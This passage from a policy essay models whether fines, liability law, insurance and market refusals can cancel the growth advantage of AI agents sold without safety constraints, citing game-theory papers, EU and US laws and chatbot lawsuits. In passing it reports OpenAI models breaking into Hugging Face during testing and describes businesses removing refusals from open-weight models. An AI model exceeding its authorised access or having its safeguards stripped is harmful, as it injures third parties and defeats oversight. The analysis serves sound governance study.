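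The Pentagon case offers the best data because the designation applied to only some customers. Comparing them with similar customers who weren't affected removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as an unpopular model or a slow summer. Suppose defence contractors' spending on Claude grew by 60% in the six months after March, while spending by similar firms without Pentagon work doubled. Then s among contractors would be 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. If contractors had provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue, s for the whole company would be about 0.01.

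The court rulings provide a second check on whether legal risk drove contractors away. A judge blocked one designation in March, the appeals court declined to suspend the other in April, and the August and September rulings again went in opposite directions. If legal risk mattered, contractors' spending should have recovered somewhat after the favourable rulings and weakened after the others. The changes may be faint, because a Pentagon official insisted that the designation still applied despite a federal judge's ruling against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic has the account records needed for both comparisons.

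Even then, the result would combine the effects of the limits and the government's retaliation. To isolate the effect of the limits, a developer would have to offer the same model at the same price under contracts with and without them, then see which contract customers chose and how their use grew. Anthropic is unlikely to run that experiment with the limit on autonomous weapons, but a developer could run it with a less important limit, such as a ban on using an agent for political campaigning.

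## Whether regulation can remove the advantage of unconstrained agents

A regulator can remove the advantage of dropping a safety constraint if developers expect to lose at least as much in penalties as they gain. The penalty needed depends on how much a developer gains, how often regulators catch violations, and how the developer's rivals and customers respond. Researchers have studied this mostly with game theory, because the laws are too new to have produced much evidence.

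### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers that compete over many rounds for a market worth b per round. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works v times as fast, where v is greater than 1. The two divide the market in proportion to their speed, which gives these earnings per round:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
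|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | vb/(v + 1) | b/2 |

Subtracting the safe developer's earnings from the unsafe developer's gives the same result in both columns:

edge = c + b(v − 1) ÷ (2(v + 1))

The basic game therefore has no frequency dependence, meaning that a developer gains the same amount by cutting corners no matter how many other developers do so.

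With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Being unsafe therefore earns a developer 1.4 more against either rival, 1 from saved costs and 0.4 from extra sales. Safety becomes the better choice once the expected fine exceeds 1.4 per round. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 14, almost six times the most an unsafe developer can earn in a round.

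Two unsafe developers also earn twice as much as two safe ones in this example, so developers would have no reason to want regulation unless unsafe work could also hurt them.

### Adding a prize and a disaster

The full model adds a large prize for the developer that finishes the race first. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends only on v and p.

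Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones but keep it with probability 1 − p. As a group, developers therefore do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

For selection to favour safety, the risk must be higher. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If the two types are equally common, safety does better when

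p > 1 − 1/(3v)

These two thresholds create three regions. With v = 1.5, they are:

| Disaster risk | Better for developers as a group | Favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners |
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the middle region. Above 78%, developers are careful even without regulation, and below 33%, safety precautions aren't worth taking. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that neglects safety.

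The lower threshold is too high for constraints that protect strangers, because the model counts only the developers' earnings as welfare. Suppose each disaster does nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer. Safety is then worthwhile above a risk of about 3% (0.33 ÷ 10). The upper threshold stays at 78%, since developers don't bear the extra harm, so regulation is needed over a much wider range of risks. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also hurt the other developer, and both thresholds stayed the same when the prize was large, but they did not include harm to people outside the race.

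### When regulators sometimes catch violators

If the prize is far away, earnings in each round matter more, and so does the chance of being caught. In the model, an unsafe developer that regulators catch earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival gets the whole market.

Detection makes the advantage of cutting corners depend on how common unsafe developers are (frequency dependence). A safe developer always benefits when an unsafe rival is caught, but an unsafe developer benefits only if it isn't caught too. If each unsafe developer is caught with probability d, the advantage of cutting corners is therefore d²b/2 larger against a safe rival than against an unsafe one.

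In the example with b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, and leaving out disasters, suppose a regulator catches half of all violations each round. An unsafe developer then earns 0.2 more than a safe one would against a safe rival, but 0.3 less against an unsafe rival. Being unsafe is therefore an advantage only when more than 60% of developers are safe, and the market settles at that share. Unsafe developers take over completely if the detection rate is below about 43%, and safe ones do if it is above 58%.

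Han and colleagues also argue that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, because developers can keep following safe practices even when they would all earn more without them. This advice has the same weakness as the lower threshold, since it is based only on what developers earn.

### Users who reward safe developers

Customers can also punish unsafe developers by refusing to buy from them, if they can tell which ones are unsafe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against each product. In its example, a sale is worth 4 to a developer and safety costs 0.5. If commentators investigate developers accurately and users follow their advice, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, so safety is more profitable even without a fine.

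The commentators don't have to be perfect. If they judge each developer correctly with probability q, and there is no fine, a safe developer earns 4q − 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 4(1 − q). Safety pays when

(2q − 1) × 4 > 0.5

which requires q to be above about 56%. Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards has the same form, with sales as the reward. However, investigating costs commentators money. Balabanova and colleagues found that accurate reporting collapsed when it did little for a commentator's reputation and mistakes did little harm to it.

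*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who do the checking themselves. Each user deals with the same developer ten times. A user who always checks stops buying after one unsafe round, while a user who always trusts keeps buying. A sale is again worth 4 and safety costs 0.5, but unsafe work now carries a fine of 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from either kind of user. An unsafe one averages 3.9 per round from a trusting user and 0.39 from one who checks. If a fraction m of users check, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 − 3.51m on average, so safety is more profitable once more than about 11% of users check.

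It is difficult to keep even that many users checking. Once nearly all developers are safe, users can save money by no longer checking, and developers can again gain by cutting corners. In one set of simulations, developers became fully safe when checks cost little. When a check cost 0.5, they cycled between safe and unsafe work, and when it cost 1, most became unsafe and users stopped buying. Safety lasted at higher checking costs when users learned by trial and error, because some kept experimenting with checks.

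Users can also check less often as they gain confidence. One strategy in the model checks every round until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, and then only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this averages 4.75 checks instead of ten. But developers in the model are either always safe or always unsafe, so it doesn't cover those who behave well until users relax and then cut corners.

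A market in which all users trust developers and all developers are safe is stable only if the fine for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. Users can help a market reach that state by checking developers, but they can't keep it there once they stop checking.

Conditional trust is also much less useful for constraints that protect strangers. If an unsafe agent still benefits its user, the user loses little by buying it. Bashir and colleagues find that, in this case, a market where everyone buys unsafe AI is stable whenever the fine is smaller than the cost of safety.

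In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) assumes that users care somewhat about harm to others. Users choose between an agent that seeks their approval and one that first audits each request for harm, and sometimes changes or refuses it. The auditing agent is less useful to the individual, and people who haven't tried it mistake its caution for stalling. As more people use it, they tell each other how the two agents actually behave, and its disadvantage shrinks. If its share of users passes a critical level, it almost always displaces the other agent; below that level, users drift back to the approval-seeking one.

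As with the temporary penalty described earlier, a regulator could require audits only until use passes the critical share. But the takeover is permanent in this model, so the effects of a badly designed audit would be permanent too. If the audit measures harms other than those the community cares about, or ignores harms that appear much later, people could end up worse off in a way that is hard to reverse.

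### Regulators also need a reason to enforce

Lenient enforcement may cost regulators less than strict enforcement. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which safety lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 and a strict regulator's fine lowers an unsafe developer's payoff by 1.5. A developer therefore does better by being safe if the regulator is strict more than a third of the time (1.5w > 0.5, where w is the probability that the regulator is strict).

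This threshold is the same whether users buy every product or buy only when the regulator is strict, but the second policy, conditional trust, gives the regulator a reason to be strict. In the model, the regulator gains 4 when people use AI, for example through taxes on sales. If people buy regardless and developers are already safe, a lenient regulator still gets the 4 and saves the cost of enforcement. If people buy only under a strict regulator, a lenient one doesn't get the 4, so the regulator does better by being strict as long as enforcement costs less than 4.

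Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the users, developers and regulators. In single games with GPT-4o, conditional trust led to more trust and safer development. With Mistral Large, it led users to withhold trust and developers to act unsafely. The two models behaved differently under the same payoffs, so these experiments are weak evidence of how real companies and governments would behave.

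### Why a fixed inspection budget creates a tipping point

Even a strict regulator can only inspect so many companies. Imagine that 200 companies deploy agents, and that a regulator inspects ten of them a year. Complaints and whistleblowers always lead it to violators. Dropping a constraint raises a company's growth by 0.05 per year, and a fine lowers it by 0.5. As violators become more common, each one is less likely to be inspected:

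| Violators | Chance of inspection | Expected penalty | Net gain from dropping the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 150 | 6.7% | 0.033 | +0.017 |

The tipping point is the fine times the number of inspections, divided by the gain from a violation: 0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.05 = 100 violators. Violations decline if there are fewer violators than this. If there are more, each one's chance of being inspected is too low for the fine to deter violations, so violations increase and that chance falls further.

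Growth can push the market past this point. If 30% of the 200 companies are violators, there are 60 violators, and the number will fall. If the market quickly doubles to 400 companies while the share of violators and the budget stay the same, there will be 120 violators, and the number will rise.

A temporary increase in inspections can reverse this. Twenty inspections a year would move the tipping point to 200 violators, so the number of violators would start to fall from 120. The regulator could return to ten inspections a year once there were fewer than 100 violators.

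The tipping point exists only because the regulator has good leads. If it chose companies at random, each of the 200 would have a 5% chance of inspection no matter how many others were violating. The expected penalty would always be 0.025, too small to offset the gain of 0.05.

### What the EU can now do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

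Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Developers can't yet tell from these early enforcement steps how likely a fine is.

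The EU has little capacity for inspections. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took three people two months, which is only a guess, the unit could do 72 a year. That would probably be enough for the companies that develop leading models, but not for the thousands of businesses that deploy agents.

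National regulators are responsible for much of the supervision of those businesses, and many countries are behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single point of contact for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

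Regulators may find it easier to enforce a trained refusal than an approval step, because they can test a refusal once in the model that everyone uses, whereas each business sets its own approval steps.

Good leads will also matter. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, reportedly criticised the EU for learning from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

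### How the fines compare with revenue

Two American states have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was signed in December 2025 and, as amended, takes effect in January 2027.

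These sums are tiny for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, it earns $40 billion a year:

| Law | Maximum fine for such a developer | Time needed to earn that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion (3% of turnover) | 11 days |
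| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 13 minutes, then 40 minutes |

The European figure overstates the deterrent for a fast-growing company, because the Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year. If a developer's annual revenue tripled, 3% of last year's turnover would be 1% of this year's.

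Even a fine of 3% of current revenue could offset only a modest alignment tax. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its sales revenue on computing, as in the earlier example of reinvested profits. Anthropic's newer weapons filters, at very roughly 0.8% of computing, would then cost 0.48% of sales. A 16% chance of the maximum fine each year would make dropping them unprofitable (0.48 ÷ 3). The older filters, at 23.7% of computing, would cost about 14% of sales, so a developer would have to pay the maximum fine almost five times a year before it lost money by dropping them. In the race game, the unsafe developer's edge over a safe rival is 58% of its earnings, far more than any of these fines.

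The power to remove a model from the European market may be a stronger deterrent than fines. A developer that makes 20% of its sales in the EU would lose 10% of its annual revenue if it had to withdraw for six months, more than three times the maximum fine.

The laws must also cover the specific constraint. SB 53 fines a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it lets the developer publish a weaker framework with an explanation. It therefore raises the cost of dropping a safeguard secretly much more than the cost of dropping it openly. The developer would also have to pay any damages that injured people win in court.

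### Costs for companies that comply

Regulation can add to the disadvantage for safe developers that it is meant to remove. If safe developers in the race game must each spend another 0.3 per round on paperwork, and unsafe ones skip it, the advantage of being unsafe rises from 1.4 to 1.7, and the expected fine must rise by 0.3 to offset it. If regulators can make every developer do the paperwork, the advantage stays at 1.4.

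Paperwork and pre-release testing are mostly fixed costs, so they weigh more on small companies. Han (2022) warns in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that heavy regulation could let a few big companies dominate the market. California limits SB 53's heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small developers but also lets them compete with fewer constraints.

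Broad penalties can also prevent worthwhile risk-taking. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes simulations in which sanctions slowed both the developer that took risks and whoever imposed the sanctions. Sanctioning all unsafe work held back useful innovation when the gain from speed outweighed the risk. Han suggests sanctioning only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment, though this depends on enough developers making one.

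### Moving to another jurisdiction

Buscemi and colleagues mention that companies might relocate to avoid burdensome rules, although their model doesn't include this. The AI Act also covers foreign providers that supply the European market or whose systems' output is used there, so a developer that moved its head office abroad would still have to give up its European sales to escape the Act.

A developer facing an EU requirement to constrain its agents would more likely offer a different version in Europe than leave the EU or apply the constraint everywhere. Suppose a developer makes 20% of its sales in the EU and loses 5% of sales wherever it applies the constraint. Leaving the EU would cost it 20% of its total sales, and applying the constraint everywhere would cost 5%. Applying it only in the EU would cost 1%, plus the expense of maintaining two versions. If that expense is less than 4%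 of total sales, the EU-only constraint is the least expensive option. X made a similar choice when it blocked some of Grok's images only in countries where they were illegal.

A European fine would then leave the selection coefficient unchanged elsewhere. If Europe remained 20% of the world market and constrained agents lost every other region, their world share would fall towards 20% rather than zero. If other regions grew faster than Europe, their share would fall below 20%.

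Developers can easily switch on a filter for one region, but they may need a separate model to limit a constraint built in during training to that region. Regional rules are therefore more likely to spread worldwide when they apply to training.

Open-weight models give companies another way to evade regulation, even if they stay in Europe. A business can download a model that meets every European requirement and remove the model's refusals on its own computers. Fining the original developer would not restore the refusals, so the regulator would have to find that business among thousands of others, with the same limited number of inspections.

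## Liability and insurance as a charge on unconstrained agents

A court can make the seller of an agent pay for harm to people who never bought it. If an agent without a fraud safeguard helps someone cheat a pensioner out of $10,000, and the seller has to compensate her, that loss becomes part of the cost of selling the agent. Damages therefore matter most for constraints that protect people other than the buyer, since few customers will pay extra for those. Damages also rise with the harm done, unlike most regulatory fines.

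### How much of the harm the seller must pay for

Suppose an unconstrained agent earns 5% more per generation than a constrained one and causes extra harm to third parties worth 8% of its revenue. If victims recover a fraction r of that harm from the seller, the agent's remaining advantage is

0.05 − 0.08r

which reaches zero at r = 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or 62.5%. If victims recover half, the unconstrained agent is still 1% ahead. If they recover 80%, it is 1.4% behind.

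Actual recovery could easily be much lower. If half the victims find out that an agent was responsible, 40% of those sue, and 60% of those who sue recover their full loss, r is only 12%. Courts would then have to award more than five times each loss to cancel unconstrained agents' advantage. If courts also mistakenly make constrained sellers pay damages worth 1% of their revenue, the share of losses that victims of unconstrained agents must recover rises from 62.5% to 75%.

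Delay also helps a fast-growing seller. If its revenue doubles every generation and damages fall due two generations after the harm, a loss equal to 8% of revenue when it occurs is only 2% of revenue when the seller pays. Even full compensation would then leave most of the 5% advantage intact, unless courts added a lot of interest.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, a seller pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the industry do. A developer without a filter can call filters experimental when hardly anyone uses them, but will struggle to say so once most of its rivals use one.

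Negligence therefore makes selection frequency-dependent. In the example above, let the chance that a court finds the missing constraint negligent rise in a straight line from 10% when no agents are constrained to 90% when all are. Assume also that every victim sues and that the winners recover their full loss:

| Constrained share | Unconstrained agent's advantage under strict liability | Chance of a negligence finding | Unconstrained agent's advantage under negligence |
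|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.0% | 18% | +3.6% |
| 30% | −3.0% | 34% | +2.3% |
| 50% | −3.0% | 50% | +1.0% |
| 70% | −3.0% | 66% | −0.3% |
| 90% | −3.0% | 82% | −1.6% |

Strict liability works like a flat penalty on unconstrained agents, regardless of what share of agents is constrained. Negligence cancels the unconstrained agents' advantage only when the constrained share passes a tipping point of about 66%. If only 80% of the harm can be traced to an agent, strict liability still cancels the advantage, but the tipping point under negligence rises to 85%. If less than about 69% of the harm can be traced, negligence never cancels the advantage.

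The Second Circuit's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits how far custom can excuse a defendant in American law. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm. The crews' private radios weren't working, so they missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, and Judge Learned Hand wrote, "One line alone did it". The court still held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper* explains that courts set the standard of care, and an industry's custom does not settle it.

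This rule raises the chance of a negligence finding when few developers use a safeguard. If that chance starts at 40% instead of 10%, the tipping point drops from 66% to 45%. If it starts above 62.5%, there is no tipping point, because unconstrained agents are at a disadvantage even when almost no agents are constrained. A court that only compares costs could reach this result, since a precaution costing 5% of revenue prevents harm costing 8%.

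Industry custom will probably still matter for AI, because a new training method is harder for a judge to assess than a ship's radio. A careful developer can help courts by publishing the overhead of its safeguards. A plaintiff could cite the low overhead of Anthropic's newer weapons filters as evidence that a similar safeguard was practical for a rival. The rule also makes it riskier for developers to loosen their safeguards together and then cite each other's practices as a defense.

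Strict liability also burdens constrained agents, which must pay for any harm they still cause. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes that strict liability discourages dangerous activity as well as carelessness, whereas a negligence rule lets a careful company expand a risky business. But the paper opposes applying strict liability to all AI, partly because doing so could neglect the technology's benefits.

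### Weil's proposal for harms nobody can compensate

Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no court to sue in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where a victim can still collect, to charge the developer for the larger risk it took.

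For example, a careless way of deploying agents might cause a $5 million accident one time in ten and a $10 trillion catastrophe one time in 100,000. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million per deployment. Courts can collect only after the smaller accidents, so they would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages for each one to cover that expected loss.

That is 200 times the compensation in the same case. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, so Weil's plan would require a major change in the law. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this objection and three others, including that small accidents linked to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find and that the resulting awards would be an unreliable guide to which precautions to take. The paper proposes instead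 that the government insure these risks and charge developers premiums based on how dangerous their systems are.

Weil acknowledges a related problem in replies to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. A developer could prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and serve as warnings to the public without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base punitive damages mainly on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This seems right, but juries would have to estimate how much that risk would fall, which AI researchers themselves dispute.

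Any form of liability is a weaker deterrent for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Consider a company with $20 million in assets whose agents have a 1% chance per generation of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company expects to pay at most $200,000, or 2% of that. A company rich enough to cover the harm would expect to pay the full $10 million for selling the same agents. Liability could therefore move dangerous work to small companies instead of ending it.

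The largest developers are less able to escape liability this way. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurance cannot cover more than about $20 billion for one company, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a bill of that size. To deal with smaller companies, Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

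Open-weight models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Their developer may have no contract with the people who download a model, no revenue from them and no way to recall the copies. If someone removes the model's refusals and uses it for fraud, liability should fall on that person, who may be anonymous. Holding the original developer liable instead would be poorly targeted, because it would penalise a lineage that was constrained on release. It might still be justified if the developer knew how easily others could remove the safeguards.

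Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deserves this role because it charges developers directly for the risks they impose. He was responding to three scholars who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The arithmetic above supports him for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for developers to pay for. For rare or hidden harms, his critics have the better case unless courts accept the punitive damages he proposes.

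### New liability laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares sellers of apps and AI tools to kettle manufacturers, who have long been liable without fault. While a seller controls the software, it can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update. Member states must write the directive into their own law, but five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

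The new liability requires a defect but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public will presumably expect more safety as constrained agents become common, so some frequency dependence remains. But under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so developers need not match every safeguard a single rival adopts.

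For many agents, the biggest gap in liability is financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money they lose, and contrasts this with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with any losses its AI agent causes. If three quarters of the harm in the earlier example is lost money, the directive covers harm worth at most 2% of revenue, which is too little to cancel a 5% advantage even if every injured person sues and wins.

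The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including harm during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI's models were still being tested, and the victim was a company, but the product liability rules compensate only individuals. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring AI liability rules back.

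US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. For now, American plaintiffs rely mostly on older state laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection.

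### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, checked court records and attorneys general's websites and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The most important ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and not the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, a missing safeguard can itself be grounds for damages.

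Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, without disclosing the terms or, in the court filings, admitting liability. The settlement left open whether Garcia would have won. Her case formally ended that October, two years after she filed it. Because the amounts are secret, other developers cannot easily work out how much they would save by adding the missing safeguards.

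In October 2025, five months after the ruling and while these cases were still under way, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s (Fortune, 2025). This is the best evidence so far that lawsuits can lead a developer to add a constraint. It is far from conclusive, because the cases had also brought bad publicity, and regulators and state attorneys general were pressing for age checks at the same time.

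Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from 404 Media showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company said the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Its failure is therefore weak evidence on whether liability drives out less constrained products.

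Dozens of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, so a buyer could take on those constraints along with the users. The platform will close if there is no suitable bid, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

OpenAI is now the main target of these lawsuits. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Developers also have fewer defences than social media companies had. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts in chatbot cases have rejected attempts to use Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users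 post.

### When insurance helps unconstrained agents

Insurance can cancel the effect of liability if the insurer does not check for safeguards. Suppose victims recover 80% of the harm in the earlier example, so an unconstrained seller pays 6.4% of revenue in damages and ends up 1.4% behind. If an insurer covers 90% of those damages and charges every seller the same premium, the unconstrained seller pays only 0.64% directly, and constrained sellers help pay for the rest through their premiums. The unconstrained seller is then ahead again, by 4.4%.

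Much AI insurance has worked roughly this way so far. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from agents falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and says insurers are starting to end it. A single fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have few past losses on which to base premiums.

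In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) says it is too early to know how widely insurers will apply them. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

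An exclusion may help constrained agents more than cheap, indiscriminate cover. In the example, it would make the unconstrained seller pay the whole 6.4% again, putting it back at a disadvantage. This works only if the seller can afford to pay claims, since a company with few assets can go without insurance and leave its victims uncompensated.

Trout and colleagues recommend premiums based on safeguards, which would avoid both problems and be due every year instead of after a long lawsuit. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. But the discount may be too small to matter. Even if constrained sellers paid half price, the full premium would have to be 8.8% of revenue to offset the 4.4% advantage that insurance restored (4.4 ÷ 0.5).

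AIUC has created a safety standard, AIUC-1, to support such pricing. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares the pricing to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags, Fortune (2025) reported. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to obtain a policy backed by the standard, after tests that simulated more than 5,000 attacks and failures, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. The tests cover harm to society as well as security and reliability. But ElevenLabs's example of an insurable risk is an agent that tells a customer something false, which its business clients already have a reason to prevent.

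The certificate helps ElevenLabs sell to cautious companies, so it could lower s even without a cheaper premium. ElevenLabs may already have had the necessary safeguards, so the certificate doesn't show that insurance made the company safer. There is still no evidence that a premium changed any developer's safeguards. AIUC could provide some by publishing which safeguards its clients added to pass, what discount they received, and whether they kept those safeguards after changing insurers.

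## Punishing defectors and the share needed to make it work

Companies and agents inside the market can also punish a defector, often sooner than outsiders such as courts, regulators and insurers. Rivals can stop sharing research with it, customers can cancel, a payment company can close its account, and other agents can decline to trade with it. The earlier tipping-point calculation did not include the cost of these refusals, such as the sale a company loses when it turns away a customer.

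### What it costs to refuse

As before, suppose that a constraint lowers an agent's growth by 0.05, and that an unconstrained agent loses 0.10 if every partner refuses it. Now suppose that refusing also lowers growth, by 0.05 for an agent that meets only unconstrained partners and refuses them all. If 5% of agents are constrained and refuse to trade with the unconstrained 95%, a refuser loses 0.05 to its constraint and almost 0.05 in trade, while an unconstrained agent loses only 0.005 to refusals. The refuser is about 0.09 behind, twice as far as a constrained agent that trades with everyone. The lost trade raises the tipping point from 50% to 67%.

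Even above the tipping point, constrained agents that trade with everyone can outgrow those that refuse to trade with unconstrained agents. Suppose 80% of agents are constrained and refuse, 10% are constrained but trade with everyone, and 10% are unconstrained. Refusals lower the unconstrained agents' growth by 0.08, more than the 0.05 they gain by avoiding the constraints. But the constrained agents that trade with everyone grow 0.005 faster than the refusers, because they keep the sales that refusers turn away. Economists call such agents second-order free-riders, since they cooperate but leave the punishing to others. If they replace too many of the refusers, defecting becomes advantageous again.

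In this example that would take more than 300 generations, even if newcomers kept the unconstrained share at 10%. Refusers lose little when there are few defectors to refuse. Getting started is the bigger obstacle, because defectors are widespread then and each refuser loses the most.

### Waiting until enough others join

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) examines how punishment can spread when punishers are rare. It models human groups of 18 that work together for about 25 rounds. Members who are willing to punish first send a costly signal. They cooperate and punish free-riders only if enough others have signalled too, so a lone punisher's only loss is from sending the signal.

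Punishers also lose less, both individually and in total, when more of them punish. In the model, punishing alone reduces an agent's payoff by 1.5 times as much as cooperating does. When four agents punish, each loses about 0.09 times as much as it would by cooperating, and the four together lose 0.375 times as much as one agent loses by cooperating.

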